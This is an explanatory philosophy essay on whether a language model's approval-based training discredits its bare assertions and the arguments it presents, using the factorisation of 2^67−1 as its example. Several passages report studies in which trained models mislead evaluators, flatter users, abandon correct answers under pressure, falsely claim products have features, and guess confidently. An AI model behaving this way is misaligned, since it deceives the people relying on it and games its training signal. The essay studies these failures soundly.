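# Debunking an AI Model's Testimony versus Debunking Its Arguments

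## What is the difference between taking a model's word and following its argument?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to ask about medicine, law, mathematics and many other subjects. Developers train the models partly by rewarding answers that human judges like. Because people sometimes like false answers, a user who learns about this training may wonder how much to trust a model's answers.

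That worry is the start of a debunking argument, which holds that a belief or claim loses support because of how it came about. For example, someone might tell a patriot "you only think your country is the best because you grew up there", which challenges the belief without addressing the country's merits.

A model's output can affect a reader's beliefs in two ways. The reader may take the model's word for something, or may follow the reasoning in the output and judge it. Suppose a user asks a model whether 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it evenly. Here are three possible replies.

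- Reply A: It is not prime.
- Reply B: It is not prime, because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.
- Reply C: It is not prime, because a published computation found its factors.

All three are correct, although the French friar Marin Mersenne claimed in the seventeenth century that the number was prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it was not, without finding any factors. Frank Nelson Cole found them and presented them to the American Mathematical Society in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (Cole, 1903). According to PrimePages' *193707721*, an entry in an online reference on primes, Cole silently worked out 2^67 − 1 on one board, multiplied the two factors on another, and sat down to a standing ovation. Corry's *Hunting Prime Numbers* quotes the story from a book that Eric Temple Bell published in 1951, nearly half a century after the event, so it may have been embellished.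 It still illustrates reply B, because Cole's audience could check the multiplication without taking his word for anything.

### Testimony

Reply A is testimony, a statement the audience is meant to believe because the speaker says it. Philosophers disagree about the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reviews several. C. A. J. Coady required the speaker to have the competence or authority to state the matter truly. Peter Graham required only that the speaker intend the audience to believe in that competence. Jennifer Lackey distinguished two kinds of testimony, so that a communication can count as testimony for a hearer who reasonably takes it to convey information, whatever the speaker intended.

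Whether a language model's output counts as testimony depends on the definition. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that scholars dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions at all. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) denies that a model supplies a speaker who takes responsibility for what it outputs. On a definition that requires such a speaker, reply A would not be testimony, but the user would still have to decide whether to believe it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids the dispute by assessing a model's outputs according to their function, as claims presented as justified and reliable, without crediting the model with beliefs. Lackey's notion of hearer testimony has much the same result, and the phrase "a model's word" requires no more than that.

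Reductionists in the theory of testimony hold that a hearer may believe a speaker only with positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. A user might get such reasons by checking a model's earlier answers. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, as when a visitor to an unfamiliar city asks a passer-by for directions. Both camps agree that the hearer must have no unanswered reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true, so a debunking argument can undermine testimony whichever camp is right.

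### Validity, soundness and what the reader can tell

An argument consists of premises offered in support of a conclusion, and a reader can in principle assess it without trusting whoever offers it. A deductive argument is meant to guarantee its conclusion. It is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example that is valid but has absurd premises: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices.

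A third property is whether the reader is justified in thinking the argument sound. This depends on the reader as well as the argument, since an argument can be sound even when the reader has no way to tell.

Reply B's full argument is that the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 is 2^67 − 1, that no product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is prime, and that 2^67 − 1 is therefore not prime. The argument is valid and sound, but a reader who has not done the multiplication has only the model's word that the product is correct. An ordinary pocket calculator can't be used to check it, because it rounds off the last digits. A reader who does the multiplication by hand, which takes about a hundred single-digit multiplications and many additions, no longer needs to rely on the model's word.

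The reader can check the factors without repeating Cole's search. Cole found them by sifting through a long list of candidates until he could write the number as a difference of two squares, 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783², and he later said the work took "three years of Sundays". Finding an error in the argument would not show that its conclusion is false. If reply B had contained a wrong digit, its argument would have failed, but 2^67 − 1 would still not be prime.

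Reply C is harder to classify. If a published computation did find factors, the number is not prime, so the argument is valid. Cole's paper exists, so the argument is also sound. Reply C is as good as reply B in both respects. Yet a reader with nothing else to go on accepts reply C's one premise only because the model supplied it, which makes it a testimonial premise. According to Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, a page in an online guide to bad reasoning, the origin of a premise can matter to whether one should believe it, but the origin of the reasoning from premises to conclusion cannot.

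A premise accepted on someone's word can be false even when a similar premise from the same person is true. Cole reports an announcement by Lucas that his calculations indicated that neither 2^67 − 1 nor 2^89 − 1 was prime. Lucas was right about the first, but in 1911 Ralph Powers, an American amateur, found that the second is prime. A reader in 1900 who accepted "it is not prime, because Lucas's calculations show as much" for both numbers would have gained one true belief and one false one. If the reader had been given two factors instead, multiplying them would have exposed any such mistake. A reader given reply C could find Cole's paper, copy out the factors and multiply them, but would then have reply B.

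### How developers make a language model

A debunking argument would appeal to the model's training history, which has several stages. In the first, developers repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. The model acquires its fluency and most of its general knowledge this way. This stage favors true claims to the extent that people tend to write true things.

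After this stage, a model is still a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and a deadline in a law on internet gambling. Developers therefore train the model further on example dialogues, so it learns to answer a question and stop.

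Next comes training for approval: adjusting the model so that its outputs score higher with human raters, or with a second model that predicts their ratings. The usual name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see a prompt and two answers to it and pick the one they prefer. Collecting a human verdict on every practice answer would cost too much, so, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, itself a language model, which gives each answer a score. In the standard version the scores connect to the raters' choices by a formula. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

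P(a rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning the comparison, and an answer 2 points ahead should win about 88 percent of the time. Developers adjust the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. They then have the language model write many answers, score each with the reward model, and shift the language model towards answers that score well. The formula has no term for whether y is true, so truth affects the score only through the raters' preferences.

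Training on tasks with checkable answers works differently, because the reward depends on whether the model solved a mathematics problem correctly or wrote a program that passed a set of tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that such rewards can teach a model to reason at length without any human preference data, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) this is now the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents. Approval training is still in use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in July 2026 that it pays workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. A current model may have been through every stage, and a user who reads reply A cannot tell which stage influenced it most. Developers can automatically grade answers to a question about primes, but not to most questions about history, politics or a user's marriage.

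Human evaluators can approve answers that are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator rates it correct, and what score it earns in training. Careful experts with no time limit can usually determine whether an answer is correct, but they are too expensive to use for training on a large scale. Ordinary evaluators are in a hurry, so they use shortcuts and miss subtle errors, and earlier studies found them approving flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. When Wen and colleagues watched their own evaluators judge computer programs, the evaluators did an average of 2.4 simple trial runs per program, while the benchmark that supplied the problems used about 34 tests for each. The training score imitates the evaluators' judgments, including their mistakes.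 Training then pushes the model toward whatever answers score highly, including wrong answers with errors that evaluators tend to miss.

Likewise, a rater who cannot factor 2^67 − 1, a 21-digit number, might prefer a confident paragraph about Mersenne's famous primes to reply A. How often this happens is an empirical question. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, and training that changed only a model's style would give little reason to doubt the content of its replies.

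### The vocabulary of debunking

A process is truth-insensitive if it would have produced the same output whether or not the output was true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is truth-insensitive even when the temperature is 20 degrees. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, describes a possible example in language models, their stock reply that they are not conscious. Šekrst found that this reply is almost absent from the large body of text that models learn from first, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers add later. If the developers would have chosen the same dialogues whether or not the models were conscious, the reply is not evidence for or against consciousness.

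Epistemologists call information that removes support for a belief a defeater, and distinguish two main types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, Mary believes she sees a sheep in a field, and then the owner tells her there are no sheep there. An undercutting defeater removes the support that evidence gave a conclusion without showing the conclusion false. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red and believes they are red, until the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but the visitor can no longer tell by looking. Debunking arguments are usually meant to undercut, since learning that a model's answer came from a bad process does not show that the answer is false.

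The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim, and so how much support there is to lose if that evidence is undermined. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. If, in plain light, a red widget looks red 95 times in 100 and a widget of another colour looks red once in 100, the ratio is 95, and looking red is excellent evidence that a widget is red. Under the red lamps every widget looks red, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

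This is hard to apply directly to reply A, because 2^67 − 1 could not have been prime, and it is unclear what a model would have answered if arithmetic had been different. It is better to consider many similar numbers. Suppose a model answers "not prime" for 90 percent of composite numbers (those that are not prime) and 30 percent of primes. The ratio of these rates is 3, so a reader who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1 in favor of the number being composite. If the model answers "not prime" to everything, the ratio is 1, and reply A gives the reader no reason to believe it even though it is true. Insensitivity to truth is therefore a matter of degree, and someone debunking a model's assertions has to argue that training for approval brings the ratio close to 1.

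Replies A and B came from the same training. Dismissing reply B for that reason looks like the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim or argument by an origin that has no bearing on its merit. Reply C has the same form as reply B but, like reply A, depends on the model's word. Does the shared training history discredit all three replies equally?

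## Does training for approval undermine trust in a model's word?

A reader who believes reply A, the bare statement that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, has only the model's word for it. A debunking argument against that belief runs as follows, where p is whatever the model asserted.

1. The model asserts p because people approved of assertions like it during training.
2. People would have approved of this assertion whether or not p was true.
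3. The reader's only reason to believe p is that the model asserted it.
4. Therefore, that reason gives p no support.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 2. We can call it "the insensitivity premise" because, if it holds, the model's assertion is truth-insensitive.

*Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) tells a story with the same structure. Landes, bored by Monet's haystack paintings and embarrassed about it, tells a companion that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. Landes then admits to having made this up to sound clever, though the remark happens to be true. A companion who took Landes's word for it no longer has a reason to believe the remark, but one who studied the village and saw the point still does.

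The argument against a model's word is also an undercutting defeater. If it succeeds, the reader goes back to what they believed before the model answered. It would be a new mistake to conclude that 2^67 − 1 is prime because a model trained for approval denied it.

Suppose the reader starts out thinking p is as likely to be true as false. If the model asserts p with probability a when p is true and b when p is false, then after hearing the assertion the reader should believe p with probability a / (a + b). For the imagined model that answered "not prime" for 90% of composite numbers and 30% of primes, a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, so the reader's belief rises to 75%. If b were also 0.9, it would stay at 50%.

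A predictable liar is more useful to the reader than a truth-insensitive speaker. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.9, a single statement from the liar would bring the reader's belief down to 10%. Landes gives the example of a friend who always understates how long he has slept. When the friend claims three hours, a listener who knows the habit can infer that he slept longer.

Training for approval can make a model's assertion weaker evidence without making a and b equal. If it raised b from 0.3 to 0.6, the reader's confidence after the assertion should be 60% instead of 75%.

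### Does a model have to care about truth?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Landes argues that language models produce bullshit in this sense because they only predict likely next words, so "there's nothing there to do the caring". Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots do so because they have a model of how people talk about the world but no model of the world itself.

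Neither point establishes the insensitivity premise. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but its reading is still worth believing because it changes when the temperature does. When people don't care whether what they say is true, their statements usually don't depend on the facts, because they seldom check. A model's statements can depend on the facts in other ways, for example through text whose writers did check.

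*The Polite Liar* gives a reason specific to training for approval. It argues that raters reward answers that look like knowledge (fluent, complete and confident) and mark down "I don't know", so truth "carries no gradient" in training. A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts a model, so the claim is that making an answer truer without making it more pleasing does not increase its reward.

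But training for approval can still reward truth when raters recognize it. A rater who knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada will mark down "Toronto", however fluent the answer is. *The Polite Liar* is therefore convincing only where raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, or don't care about the difference.

### What approval does to assertions

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Machine Bullshit*, using a simulated shop where a model advised customers who could see only the prices. In each scenario, they controlled whether the model's private information showed that the cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't show either. They compared the statements of Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. The first four rows below give their measurements.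 The last two are calculated from the formula above, for a reader who initially thinks the item is as likely to have the feature as not.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "it has the feature" when it does | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Model says "it has the feature" when it does not | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Model says "it lacks the feature" when it does | 61.9% | 25.8% |
| Model says "it lacks the feature" when it does not | 3.7% | 1.2% |
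| Reader's belief that the item has the feature, after being told so | 88% | 59% |
| Reader's belief that the item lacks the feature, after being told so | 94% | 96% |

Training made the model's statement "it has the feature" much weaker evidence that the feature was there. The statement's likelihood ratio fell from 7.4 to 1.4, close to 1, the value at which it would give the customer no information. When the model had no information about the feature, it claimed the feature was there 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. Meanwhile, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score rose above 80%.

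The trained model rarely told customers that an item lacked the feature, but when it did, it was almost always right. Shoppers reason the same way about a salesperson who admits that the cheaper product won't do. So the debunking argument can succeed against one of a model's statements and fail against another, depending on which one people would have liked to hear.

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" by asking it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave each option. These estimates changed much less than its statements to customers did. The model still had the information but had stopped reporting it reliably, so a customer who saw only its statements could not rely on them.

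The experiment's setup favors the debunker. Customers could not see whether the feature was there, so their immediate satisfaction could hardly depend on it. The experiment shows what happens when people reward claims they cannot check, but not how often developers' raters are in that position.

### Sycophancy

Much of the other evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training for approval makes it worse. Take a question on which the user holds a false belief, and let q be the share of the model's answers that endorse the belief before training. In an idealized version of the training, that share changes by

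q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

m₁ is the average weight training gives to answers that endorse the belief, m₀ is the average weight for answers that do not, and Z is the average over all answers. An answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward. Sycophancy increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. If raters reliably preferred corrections, the same training would reduce sycophancy.

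The factor q(1 − q) also matters. Suppose agreeing answers get twice the weight of correcting ones. A model that endorsed the false belief 20% of the time will then endorse it 33% of the time, while a model that endorsed it 1% of the time will rise to 2%. Training for approval therefore changes little where a model already gives the right answer almost every time. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoring agreement were common and shifted the model's behavior in every configuration tested.

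Truthfulness is what people mention most often when surveys ask what they want from AI, but they may not prefer it in conversation. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different standing instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for a version told to agree with the user. The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the version with no special instructions.

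The policy questions had no answer key, so participants were not marking answers down for being correct. They seem to have disliked a manner that came with accuracy. They also did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which suggests that flattery beyond the usual level does little to raise ratings.

### Is training for approval to blame?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is to blame for sycophancy. They tested three families of models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the versions trained only on text and example dialogues already scored at least 92% as high as the versions that had also had preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One test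 measured how often a model gave up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when a user disputed it. Preference training lowered that rate from 53.4% to 48.0% in one family and from 50.9% to 45.1% in another, and raised it from 60.5% to 63.8% in the third.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated two behaviors. When the question included a claim about the answer, even models trained only to predict text shifted towards the claim, and they shifted further when it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. When the user objected after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), these models mostly kept their answers, but every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than the model it came from.

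These results conflict over how easily a model gives in when it has been trained only to predict text. Yang and colleagues found that such models abandoned correct answers at least 59% of the time, but their simulated user escalated from a simple objection to arguments and citations. Yao and colleagues also tried a simple objection alone. A model may give in to an apparent reason but not to mere displeasure. The further training that Yao and colleagues studied also included example dialogues, so their finding does not isolate training for approval as the cause.

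This casts doubt on premise 1, which says that the model makes its assertion because people approved of assertions like it. The debunker can repair the premise by appealing to training as a whole, since developers choose example dialogues that they like, and the human-written text a model learns from already contains a good deal of flattery. The reader needs to know whether the model's assertions vary with the truth. If they don't, it doesn't matter which stage of training is responsible.

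Training for approval does matter to someone who wants to build a better model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that learns from a fixed body of data and is never rewarded for how anyone responds to its outputs. It would treat most text as a record that somebody claimed something, and estimate separately whether the claim was true. Approval would not directly shape its answers, though they could still be wrong for lack of data. The design for preparing the data is still a list of requirements.

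The evidence on sycophancy also bears on the common habit of asking a model "are you sure?" to see whether it backs down. If the model retracts correct answers as readily as incorrect ones, its retraction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the user should ignore it.

### Guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain a kind of false assertion that doesn't involve flattery. Many facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

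Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only help a model's score. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn.

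A model that picks a date at random will name any given date with a probability of about 1 in 365, whether or not it is the right one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer is not evidence. The same model's answer about Einstein's birthday looks no different to a reader, but it is excellent evidence, because the date appeared many times in its training data and the model seldom gets it wrong.

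Training on checkable answers does not automatically solve this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model still scores better on average by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues suggest subtracting points for mistakes. With a penalty of 9 points, answering improves a model's average score only when it is more than 90% sure. A reader could learn much more from the assertions of a model that followed such a rule.

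A confident tone is currently weak evidence that a model's answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models expressed some doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones (some of the questions were deliberately ambiguous). An answer with no expressed doubt therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, enough to raise a reader's confidence that it is right from 50% to 54%.

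Better internal estimates would not fix the problem by themselves. *The Polite Liar* describes a hypothetical model that gives 50 answers, each with 70% internal confidence, and gets 35 right, so its estimates are perfectly calibrated. If it phrases each answer as "The answer is X", a reader who believes them all will still be wrong 15 times.

### Can a track record restore trust?

The insensitivity premise is too strong as a general claim. Text prediction partly favors the truth, and raters often know the answer or can look it up. Kalai and colleagues note that training after the text-prediction stage, including training on human feedback, has reduced some errors that models pick up from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

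A reader can also set the training history aside and challenge premise 3. Someone who knows how often a model has been right about similar questions has a reason to believe it beyond the bare assertion. The training history is only indirect evidence about the probabilities a and b. If testers have measured a and b by asking the model many questions with known answers, the reader should use those measurements, even if the training sounded unpromising.

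Magnus doubts that this works for chatbots. Checking a source on familiar topics is a good guide to its reliability on unfamiliar ones only if its knowledge is unlikely to run out just where the reader's does. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's did. But in 2023 Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well and then produce nonsense about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name. One reply gave the thesis's namesakes as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Developers also keep changing their models, so last month's record may in effect belong to a different source.

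The chatbot in this example is long out of date, but Kalai and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to expect the same pattern in later ones, since facts that are rare in the training text are the hardest to learn. Magnus's objection limits what a track record can show, but a track record can still be useful if testers ask questions as obscure as the reader's, use the same version of the model, and put it under the same kind of pressure from the user. Testers also need to know the right answers. If they only count the answers that seem right to human evaluators, they are measuring approval again, and Wen and colleagues found that evaluators accept some wrong answers.

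The debunking argument is therefore stronger in some domains than in others. It is weakest in arithmetic and much of programming, where developers can reward correct results directly and anyone can measure the success rate. It is also weak for well-known facts, which appear often in the training text and which raters recognize. Reply A concerns arithmetic, so a reader who knew that the model had done well on similar numbers could reasonably believe it.

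A model's word may be very weak evidence about obscure facts, though the main causes are missing information and tests that reward guessing. In medicine and law, the insensitivity premise is more plausible because ordinary raters often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Even there, experts can still establish the model's track record.

The argument is strongest when a user asks whether their novel is good, whether they were right in a quarrel, or whether their political opinions are sound. People have clear preferences about these answers, and there are no agreed correct answers against which to check the model's record. Even then, an unwelcome answer deserves more trust than a welcome one, as it did in the simulated shop.

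### Testimony or instrument reading?

Some philosophers would object that this treats a model as a witness when it is more like a gauge. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) identifies three assumptions behind the usual refusal to count machines as witnesses: a witness must intend to testify, be open to criticism as a responsible agent, and be something one can trust rather than merely rely on. Even Lackey, whose notion of hearer testimony seems to suit chatbots well, limits testimony to persons.

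In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text does not meet the first requirement. A model with further training for correctness may meet it, but users still cannot sanction the model.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a moral argument. Almotahari argues that assertion depends on cooperation, and that a cooperative speaker respects the listener's aims in the conversation. Anyone who shows us such respect is owed respect in return. We owe none to present-day models, so they cannot be showing us respect and therefore cannot make assertions. Readers who think we might owe something to a model will not accept this argument.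 Almotahari suggests that models may instead be like reliable clocks, from which we can learn the time although they do not tell us anything.

The debunking argument applies on either view, because an instrument's readings are also worth believing only if they vary with what it measures. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". One is a laboratory instrument that technicians check against known standards. The other is a language model that produces the sentence because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, but only the instrument would probably have given a different number if there had been less lead.

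The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony", but holds that a passenger who discovers that no human is speaking can go on believing them. That is reasonable because the railway updates the announcements to match the trains. If the railway instead announced whatever arrival times kept passengers happiest, they would have no reason to believe the announcements, whether a recording or a stationmaster was speaking.

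Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", for statements that an AI generates without direct human involvement and that people experience much as they would a person's statement. He defines someone as gaining knowledge in this way if the system states that p and p is true. This is too generous, since a randomly chosen birthday that happened to be right would count as knowledge. The definition also needs a condition that ties the output to the truth, which, according to the debunking argument, a model fails to meet.

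The dispute does affect who has the burden of proof. If models testify, a non-reductionist can believe them by default, and the debunker has to supply a good reason for doubt. On the instrument view, a model is like an unfamiliar gauge, which nobody is entitled to believe by default. The reader needs evidence of reliability from the start, and the debunker need only point out that it is missing. Magnus similarly advises readers not to trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly. A carefully compiled track record would be such a reason.

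### People want approval too

Human speakers also learn to say what other people like. Parents praise children for polite answers, teachers reward confident ones, and doctors may depend on good reviews from patients. If this kind of history discredits a model's word, it seems to discredit everyone's.

People do discount testimony for this reason. Freiman cites the historian Steven Shapin's study of science in seventeenth-century England, where people trusted a gentleman's word partly because he was free of the economic pressures that might tempt a merchant or laborer to distort the truth. Readers today similarly discount product reviews that the manufacturer paid for.

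Most people also have other reasons to get things right. They can see for themselves whether it is raining, and if they send a friend to the wrong station, the friend will complain. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams. Students later learn outside school that admitting uncertainty can be worthwhile, but developers keep grading models by exam. Different people also make different mistakes, so asking a second person is often a useful check. Magnus thinks asking a second chatbot is little better than asking the first one again.

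These differences are matters of degree, and some are shrinking. A model that runs its own program and reads the error message gets a correction from the world, much as the person with the wrong station did. The objection does rule out dismissing a model's word merely because approval helped to shape it, since by that standard no teacher, doctor or journalist would be worth believing either.

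## Is it a fallacy to reject an argument because of where it came from?

Suppose a user who has read about training for approval refuses to believe either reply A or reply B. Refusing to believe reply A, which only states that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, is reasonable if the user knows nothing about the model's record in arithmetic. But reply B gives two factors, and a user who dismisses them without multiplying, just because of how the model was trained, seems to commit the genetic fallacy.

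### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler reviewed Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* and accused it of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation", by which he meant putting psychology in the place of logic. Reference books often trace the modern name, "genetic fallacy", to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's 1934 logic textbook. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) describes the original error as confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with how it arose. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) connects this error with Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream belongs to the context of discovery, and the experiments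 that persuaded other chemists belong to the context of justification.

Later textbooks extended the term to beliefs of every kind. Some apply it only to rejecting a claim because of its origin, but Klement points out that the usual explanation, that origin has no bearing on merit, counts equally against accepting a claim because of its origin. In Klement's example, which could almost be about a language model, a politician takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would not elect her otherwise. It would be a fallacy to conclude that her position is wrong, or to conclude that it is right if she had instead taken it at the cost of campaign donations.

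The writer C. S. Lewis attacked the same habit in a 1941 essay and named it "Bulverism" after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he doesn't need to refute opponents if he can assume they are wrong and explain what led them into error.

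Lewis compares this with a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. Anyone who suspects wishful thinking has to check his sums. The man's psychology is irrelevant unless the sums are wrong, in which case it may help explain the mistake.

This is good advice about reply B, because anyone can do the multiplication. It doesn't apply to reply A. If the man asks a friend for a loan and says he has a large balance without showing the accounts, the friend has no sums to check. The man's tendency toward wishful thinking is then a good reason for the friend to hesitate.

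### When origin is relevant

The cause of someone's belief that the cat is on the mat can be evidence of whether it is there, even though the fact itself depends only on the cat and the mat. Klement observes that a person with good eyesight who looks at the mat in daylight from a few feet away is almost always right about whether the cat is there, so a belief formed that way is probably true.

A belief's origin less often shows that the belief is false. Learning that a belief came from a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, removes a reason for holding it but isn't evidence against it. The origin would be evidence against the belief if the source were what Klement calls anti-reliable, meaning wrong much more often than right, like a predictable liar. Such sources are rare, though Klement mentions teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their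 parents believe.

Origin also matters when somebody has already appealed to it. Klement (2002) imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering why. The best explanation may be that he read it in a newspaper, in which case he is probably right. Evidence that he had only guessed would undermine this reasoning, and it would not be fallacious to raise it. A user who trusts reply A reasons similarly that the model probably says the number is not prime because its training taught it something about primes. A debunker who describes the training differently is disputing a step in the user's reasoning.

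### Four conclusions from one fact

Someone who learns that an output came from training for approval might draw any of these conclusions:

- The claim is false.
- The model's assertion gives the claim no support.
- The model's argument for the claim is unsound.
- A reader who has checked the argument and found it sound should doubt that finding.

It is a fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because of where it came from, unless the training made the model anti-reliable. When the trained shop assistant in Liang and colleagues' experiment said a feature was there, that was still slight evidence that it was. The model that Naveed and Fain told to agree with its user was usually wrong, but their simulated user always pressed for a wrong answer. To infer that the model's answer was false, someone would already have to know that the user was mistaken.

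If a model's assertions don't vary with the truth, it can be good reasoning to conclude that its assertion of a claim gives the claim no support. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) discusses when we may similarly discount other people's word because we think they are biased.

It is a fallacy to conclude from an argument's origin that the argument is unsound. The product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 is the same whoever suggests multiplying them. The exception is an argument with a premise about its own origin. If a model argues "You can believe me, because my developers rewarded me only for telling the truth", its training history may show that the premise is false.

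An argument's origin can also indicate how likely it is to be sound before anyone has read it. A mathematics journal that receives its fiftieth amateur proof that π equals 22/7 may throw it away unread, and a reader with little time may skip a model's long argument on an unimportant question. But these are decisions about how to spend time, and neither the editor nor the reader has found a flaw. Someone who has already done the multiplication in reply B can't use lack of time as a reason to reject that reply's argument.

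It is harder to say whether readers should doubt their own assessment. Klement imagines having just proved a surprising theorem by an intricate proof and wondering whether it can be right. He might reassure himself by recalling that he is usually right when he accepts a proof. Unlike the proof, this reassurance appeals to his psychology, so he should be less confident if he accepted the proof under great stress, in a hurry, or under pressure to publish.

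So facts about how someone came to accept an argument can be a good reason to check it again. In Klement's example, however, those facts concern the person who did the checking. Training for approval is a fact about the model, so a debunker who wants to cast doubt on the reader's assessment has to show that the training affects how well the reader can check the argument.

### The debunking argument against an argument

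The argument against a model's word had three premises. Here is the closest equivalent for an argument that a model presents.

1. The model presents the argument because people approved of arguments like it during training.
2. People would have approved of this argument whether or not it was sound.
3. The reader's only reason to believe the conclusion is that the model presented an argument for it.
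4. Therefore, that reason gives the conclusion no support.

Premise 3 is true of a reader who sees two long numbers, is impressed, and moves on, but not of a reader who has done the multiplication. That second reader believes the conclusion because the argument passed a check. Premises 1 and 2 describe the model and the people who rated its answers, not the check.

To get the argument working again, the debunker has to replace premise 3 with two others:

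- The reader's only reason to believe the conclusion is that the argument passed the reader's own check.
- The check would have passed the argument whether or not it was sound.

We can call the second of these "the insensitive-check premise". It has the same role in the argument as the insensitivity premise had for assertions, but it is a claim about the reader as well as the model.

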